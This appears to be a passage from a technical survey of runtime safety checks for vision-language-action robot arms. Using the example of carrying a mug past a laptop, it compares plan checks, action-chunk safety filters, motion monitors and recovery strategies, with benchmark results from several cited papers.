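No published study appears to have changed the numbers in MolmoAct's own trace, or the codes in its depth map, and measured the effect on its actions. Lee and colleagues steered the model with a line drawn on the image, which bypasses its own trace. Fang and colleagues compared two separately trained versions of MolmoAct2, one with depth reasoning and one without. Their comparison shows whether depth reasoning improves success, but not whether the actions depend on a particular depth map.

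To test the trace, an experimenter would have to shift the route, keep the shifted route fixed on the table, supply the remaining part of it before every chunk of actions, and compare the paths over the whole carry. Changing the trace's numbers once would not be enough, because each chunk lasts only about half a second and a bend further along the trace should barely affect the first one. If the software always picks the most likely token, there is no random noise to use as a baseline, but the response ratio can still be used.

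A depth map is harder to test because it describes the scene, so when it is changed there is no single motion to expect. An experimenter could insert the codes from a picture in which the laptop is 10 cm closer to the mug's route. If the arm didn't move away, the depth map would be of little use for avoiding the laptop. Changing the whole block of cells around the laptop would test MolmoAct2-Think better than changing a few codes at random, because its training included random codes.

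The choice of scenes would matter as much as the size of the shift. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that a plan has most influence where the image leaves several options open, such as when a laptop sits on a table with equal room on both sides. A trace that works there may have far less effect where every demonstrator passed the laptop on the same side, so the test should include both kinds of scene and report their results separately.

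## Checking the plan, the actions and the motion while the robot runs

A robot that followed its plans closely in testing may still deviate from one in use, so someone has to check it while it runs. Some engineers would check the commands about to reach the motors rather than the plan.

### The action chunk as a short plan

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, treat the action chunk itself as a predicted path. Each action gives the end effector's velocity, so a program can calculate where the gripper will be after i actions:

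p_i = p_0 + Δt × (v_1 + … + v_i)

Here p_0 is the gripper's current position and Δt is the time each action takes. Ten actions at 20 per second give ten positions over the next half second. If the arm moves at 20 cm per second, these positions cover 10 cm of the path along which it carries the mug.

A program can test these positions against the laptop just as it would test waypoints. Faithfulness is mostly not a concern, because the robot has no other source of commands for that half second. The remaining question is how accurately the low-level controller follows the positions, which engineers can measure in centimetres. A chunk check would have worked even on the original version of Xie and colleagues' system, whose endpoints had almost no effect on the actions.

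### How a safety filter corrects an action

Most checks of this kind use a safety filter, a separate program that changes or blocks any commanded action that would break a distance rule. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS that works with existing VLAs without retraining them.

AEGIS first has a VLM name the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras supply points on its surface, and software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. Then, 20 times a second, the filter looks for the action u closest to the policy's own action u_VLA that satisfies a limit on how fast the gap h between the ellipsoids may shrink:

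minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

A function h used in this way is a control barrier function. Hu and colleagues set α to 10, so a gap of 2 cm may shrink by at most 20 cm a second, and a gap of 1 cm by at most 10 cm a second. An arm heading straight for the laptop at 20 cm a second would get no correction until the gap narrowed to 2 cm. To enforce the mug rule, an engineer would have to subtract the 10 cm clearance from h and enlarge the gripper's ellipsoid to include the mug.

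To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a 1,600-run version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles near the target object or across the arm's route. When the arm could move but not rotate its gripper, π0.5 avoided all collisions in 18.7 per cent of runs without the filter and 77.9 per cent with it. Task success rose from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it needed.

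Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to violations of this condition, which occurred when the VLM named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software trimmed its shape too much. The software discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the object's centre, which for a laptop would probably include the corners of the screen.

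With rotation allowed, the filter raised average success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent but lowered success on the long tasks from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

### Correcting the whole chunk

AEGIS corrects one action at a time, after the policy has finished generating it. English and colleagues intervene during generation. π0.5 turns random noise into a chunk in ten steps, and after each step their program calculates the ten positions, tests them against the obstacles and makes the smallest change that keeps them clear. The corrected chunk goes into the next step, so the policy can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

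| Method | No collision | Task success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| English and colleagues | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

The newer method had an advantage in this comparison because it took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. However, in *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter much like AEGIS with exact starting positions. On the same kinds of scene, it avoided collisions in about 79 per cent of runs on average and completed the task in about 70 per cent. Exact positions alone therefore seem to add little to AEGIS's results, and correcting the whole chunk probably accounts for much of the newer method's gain in task success.

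Even with exact positions, the robot hit something in about one run in six. The method represents obstacles as spheres, which can be a poor fit, and it doesn't model the arm beyond the gripper. The required margin was also only 1 cm, a tenth of the margin needed for the mug.

### Which objects count as obstacles

A filter needs the position and shape of every obstacle, and it must not treat the object the robot is supposed to touch as an obstacle. AEGIS uses a VLM to choose the obstacle, which is too slow to repeat at every step. Park and colleagues instead use a signal from inside the policy. They found that one attention head in π0.5, a component that gives more weight to some parts of the image than others, reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If no object clearly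 stands out, the filter treats them all as obstacles. If no safe action exists, the robot stops.

With moving obstacles, the robot collided in 27 per cent of runs on average with this procedure, compared with 71 per cent with the filter that located its obstacle only at the start. When the obstacles were still, it collided slightly more often than with that filter, in 27 per cent of runs compared with 21 per cent. The whole procedure takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 actions a second.

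Someone using this filter for the mug would have to train its object tracker to find laptops and hands, because the filter ignores any object the tracker misses. The filter also protects only the gripper. *VLPSA*, a filter from September 2026, covers the whole arm and the object it holds. *VLPSA* notes that obstacles along the route are hard for gripper-only filters because the held object needs protection throughout the carry, as the mug does. Its tests, too, used correct labels instead of the VLM that would normally identify the obstacles.

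Nearly all these figures come from simulation. *LIBERO-Safety* cautions that its simulated tests can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people, and the same limits apply to the simulated results here.

### What a longer plan adds

Half a second of warning is enough to avoid hitting a laptop that stays still. An arm moving at 20 cm a second travels 10 cm during a half-second action chunk, and it needs only about 5 cm to react and stop. Those who favour checking actions are right that, for this kind of collision, a reliable check on the chunk protects the laptop better than any check on a trace.

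A longer plan helps with problems that can arise even when each chunk of actions is safe. For example, the arm may carry the mug into a narrow gap between the screen and a wall, where every small correction is blocked. English and colleagues describe such deadlocks as a weakness of filters that consider only the next action, and looking ten actions ahead only postpones the problem. Once stuck, the robot has to stop with a full mug held beside the laptop. If the checker had rejected the plan at the start, the robot would have left the mug on the table.

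People can also read a planned path drawn on an image, but not two lists of velocities a second. They might notice from the path that the robot is about to take the mug to the wrong shelf, even though every action chunk on the way would pass a collision test.

These benefits depend on the robot following its plan. If the arm makes only a tenth of any planned detour, checking the plan gives almost no early warning. The plan check is therefore best used to reject bad routes early, with the chunk check as the main protection against collisions.

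### Depth against the policy's own signals

An alternative that would need fewer resources is to detect danger from the policy's own signals, such as low confidence in its next move. Pham and colleagues tested this in their navigation benchmark by checking whether several signals at each decision predicted a collision in the robot's next three steps.

A signal's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous moment above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the main set of routes, a clearance estimate from depth cameras had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the policy. Signals computed from the policies' own scores for their options, such as how evenly those scores were spread, ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. A signal well below 0.5 is still useful if reversed, but whether a signal needed reversing varied between policies.

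The robot's recent movements scored highest, at 0.86 to 0.98, mainly because a robot that has just failed to move forward will fail again if it repeats the step. This pattern can't warn of a first collision. At places where the robot hadn't yet been stuck, depth still scored 0.71 to 0.85, and the policies' signals scored 0.48 to 0.65.

Pham and colleagues then built a guard that blocks a forward step if the depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance or if the robot has already been stuck in the same pose. The guard turns the robot towards a clear direction, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. In a simulator where obstacles stop the robot, the guard cut the number of steps with a collision by 62 to 98 per cent and raised task success by 7 to 29 percentage points. Where the simulator lets robots slide along walls, success hardly changed, but a larger share of the successful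 runs had no collisions.

For one policy, replacing the guard's predictions with the simulator's exact map raised the share of runs that succeeded without any collision from 39 to 61 per cent, so the guard's main weakness was locating obstacles. A robot arm has a different body and tasks, but the result supports working on depth sensing before trying to interpret the policy's confidence.

### Choosing the actions that match the plan

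A safety filter changes an action without checking it against the plan. Another approach is to have the policy propose several action sequences and pick one whose outcome matches the plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a policy that writes a short text plan, such as picking up a can of soup.

They generate ten action sequences from the same text and run each in a simulator until the policy would write its next step. A VLM (GPT-4o in their tests) then receives the first image of the task, the predicted final image and the text, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

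The method succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of trials on familiar tasks. With a new camera angle and background, it succeeded in only 45 per cent, though this was more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 15 per cent over earlier work. Choosing among ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, which fits within a half-second chunk.

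The VLM compares the plan with the final image only, so a sequence passes even if the mug crosses the keyboard, as long as it lands in the right place. A checker could catch this with little extra computation by measuring the mug's distance from the laptop throughout each simulated sequence. On a real robot, a learned model or a digital copy of the scene would have to replace the simulator, and its errors would affect both the VLM's judgement and the measured distances.

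*TrAct* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses point tracks instead of text. Its policy, a modified π0.5, outputs each chunk of 16 actions with the paths that seven points on the gripper should take across the image. It generates 16 to 20 of these pairs of actions and tracks. A video model then generates a video of what would happen if the gripper followed each set of tracks, a second model scores each video against the instruction, and the robot executes the actions paired with the highest-scoring video.

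| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| Tracks and actions, without selection | 44% | 55% |
| Selection, video predicted from actions | 49% | 66% |
| Selection, video predicted from tracks | 55% | 76% |

The last two rows differ only in what the video model receives, so they are good evidence that tracks predict the outcome better than raw commands do. But the system does not check whether the chosen actions would produce the chosen tracks. Someone could approve a video of the mug passing safely in front of the laptop when the paired actions would carry the mug over the keyboard.

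A program could test this before the arm moves. Cao and colleagues made the gripper tracks for training by projecting the robot's recorded poses into the image. A checker with a calibrated camera could project the poses that the chunk would produce in the same way and measure how far they fall from the predicted tracks.

Speed is a harder problem. Each decision takes about 2.4 seconds but covers a chunk of actions that lasts only about one second, at the 15 steps per second Cao and colleagues used in their demonstrations. The three-second carry would need three decisions, and the arm would spend most of its time waiting.

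Selection also works only if the policy proposes a suitable candidate. In the navigation benchmark, only 0.4 to 4 per cent of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the policy scored nearly as highly. Cao and colleagues increase the variety of their candidates, which should help, but a selector must still be able to reject all of them.

### Three checks in order

The following procedure combines these methods. It assumes that the plan gives three-dimensional positions and that a program can calculate the position of the whole arm from the chunk.

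1. Before the robot lifts the mug, ask for a plan of the whole carry. Label the mug and the laptop, test the route and refuse it if it breaks a rule. Repeat the test on every later plan.
2. Before each chunk, take a new depth image and calculate where the arm and the mug will go, starting from their measured positions. Correct or reject the chunk if it breaks the clearance rule or strays too far from the plan.
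3. While the arm moves, compare its measured position with the plan at least 20 times a second, and stop if the difference exceeds the limit.
4. After a stop, ask for a new plan. If that fails too, ask a person.

*TravExplorer* (2026) describes a simple version of the third step for a robot that explores buildings. After each forward move, the software compares the robot's predicted and measured positions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it treats the path as blocked, marks the space in front of the robot as occupied and plans again.

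For an arm, the program can measure how far the gripper is from either the nearest point on the plan or the point it should have reached by now. An arm that has jammed against the table may still be on its route, so only the second test would reveal the jam. That test requires a plan with times, which a trace usually lacks. With a 2D trace, the program can only compare positions in the image, so it can't detect movement along the camera's line of sight. A 5 cm deviation across the image, one metre from the camera, is about 11 steps on MolmoAct's grid.

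### One second of the carry

Suppose the policy writes a new plan every second and a new action chunk every half second. If the arm moves at 20 cm a second, each plan covers 20 cm and each chunk covers 10 cm. The plan leaves 12 cm between the mug's surface and the laptop, so it passes the 10 cm rule. The motion check stops the arm if it is more than 5 cm from the plan.

If the next chunk bends 3 cm towards the laptop, the gap falls to 9 cm and the chunk check rejects it. The motion check alone would have allowed it, because 3 cm is within its limit.

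Suppose the chunk is fine, but someone knocks the arm towards the laptop. The motion check triggers a stop when the arm is 5 cm off the plan, and by then the gap is down to 7 cm. If the arm is moving straight at the laptop at 20 cm a second, it can travel another 1 cm before the next position reading, 2 cm during the reaction time and 3 cm while braking, which leaves the mug 1 cm from the laptop. The check prevents a collision, but the mug still comes closer than the 10 cm the rule allows. For the check alone to guarantee 10 cm, the plan would have to keep the mug 21 cm away.

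| What goes wrong | Plan check | Chunk check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan passes 6 cm from the laptop | Yes | Yes, if the chunk follows the plan | No |
| The plan is clear, but the chunk heads for the laptop | No | Yes | Only after 5 cm |
| A knock pushes the arm 6 cm off its route | No | At the next chunk | Yes |
| Someone slides the laptop towards the route | No | At the next chunk | No |
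| The elbow is about to hit the screen | No | Yes | No |
| The mug slips in the gripper | No | No | No |
| The camera places the laptop 4 cm too far away | No | No | No |
| The mug's label is "empty", but it is full | No | No | No |

An extra check could cover the slipping mug. *DiMuRe* (2026) describes a monitor that first checks how far the gripper is open, then compares the object's motion with the gripper's. If the object has moved too little or isn't visible enough to the camera, the monitor doesn't count it as held. A checker could then stop the carry.

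The last two failures are harder to catch because every check uses the same wrong information. A second camera could reveal the position error, and someone could confirm the label before the robot starts. A hand that reaches in suddenly is a separate problem. It can cross most of the table within one action chunk, so the robot needs a sensor that continuously monitors the separation distance.

Short plans can also hide drift, because each new plan starts from wherever the arm is and resets the deviation to zero. An arm that drifted 4 cm in the same direction during each of three plans would end up 12 cm off the original route without ever exceeding the 5 cm limit. The checker should therefore also measure deviation from the full route it approved at the start.

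### What to do after a breach

A robot that only stops when a check finds a problem stays stuck. Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026), in *CoFreeVLA*, tested a way to recover on a robot whose two arms could hit each other. Their program estimates the risk of a collision from the camera images, the arms' positions and the planned actions. If the risk exceeds 0.85, the program blocks the action and moves the arms apart. It lets the policy resume once the risk has stayed at or below 0.30 for several cycles.

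Without any check, one policy had collisions in 62 per cent of trials and completed 40 per cent of its tasks. Blocking risky actions reduced collisions to 42 per cent, and adding the recovery movement reduced them to 34. The complete system, which also adjusts the policy's actions, had collisions in 25 per cent of trials and completed 56 per cent of tasks. With blocking alone, 31 per cent of blocked runs went on to succeed, compared with 82 per cent with the complete system. Using separate levels for stopping and resuming reduced the share of control steps blocked from 22 per cent to 10, probably because the program no longer kept switching on and off near a single threshold.

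Recovery movements need the same checks as any other movement. In the navigation benchmark, about half or more of the collision steps that remained with the guard on happened during the guard's escape moves, when the robot hit a boundary that the depth cameras hadn't shown. For the mug, the safest first response is usually to slow down smoothly and hold it upright, since a sudden stop could spill the coffee.

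A new plan should start from the arm's measured position and account for what caused the stop, or the policy may well propose the same route again. The checker also has to limit the number of attempts. After three depth warnings in a row, the navigation guard lets the robot proceed so that false alarms don't trap it. That may be acceptable for a robot that might brush against a wall, but if a robot is carrying coffee over a keyboard, the checker should alert a person after repeated refusals.

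The checks can also conflict. If the safety filter moves the mug 6 cm around an obstacle, the motion check will stop the arm for leaving its plan. When a correction exceeds the deviation limit, the software should pause and request a new plan that includes the detour, because nobody has approved the new route.

Some close approaches are intentional. Liu and colleagues show a run in which their program interrupted a robot that was correctly removing the cap from a pen, and the task failed. If the mug had to go on a coaster 8 cm from the laptop, the 10 cm rule would also block every correct placement. Someone has to decide before the robot starts whether to allow an exception, and the program should apply any exception only to the final approach.

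When the robot asks for help, the person needs to see the planned route, the predicted motion of the next chunk and the rule that caused the stop. It is even better if the robot asks before it lifts the mug. Park and colleagues found that π0.5's attention to the target early in a run predicted whether the task would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.89 over 80 runs. The robot could therefore ask for help when this early attention is weak, although the result concerns task success, not collisions.
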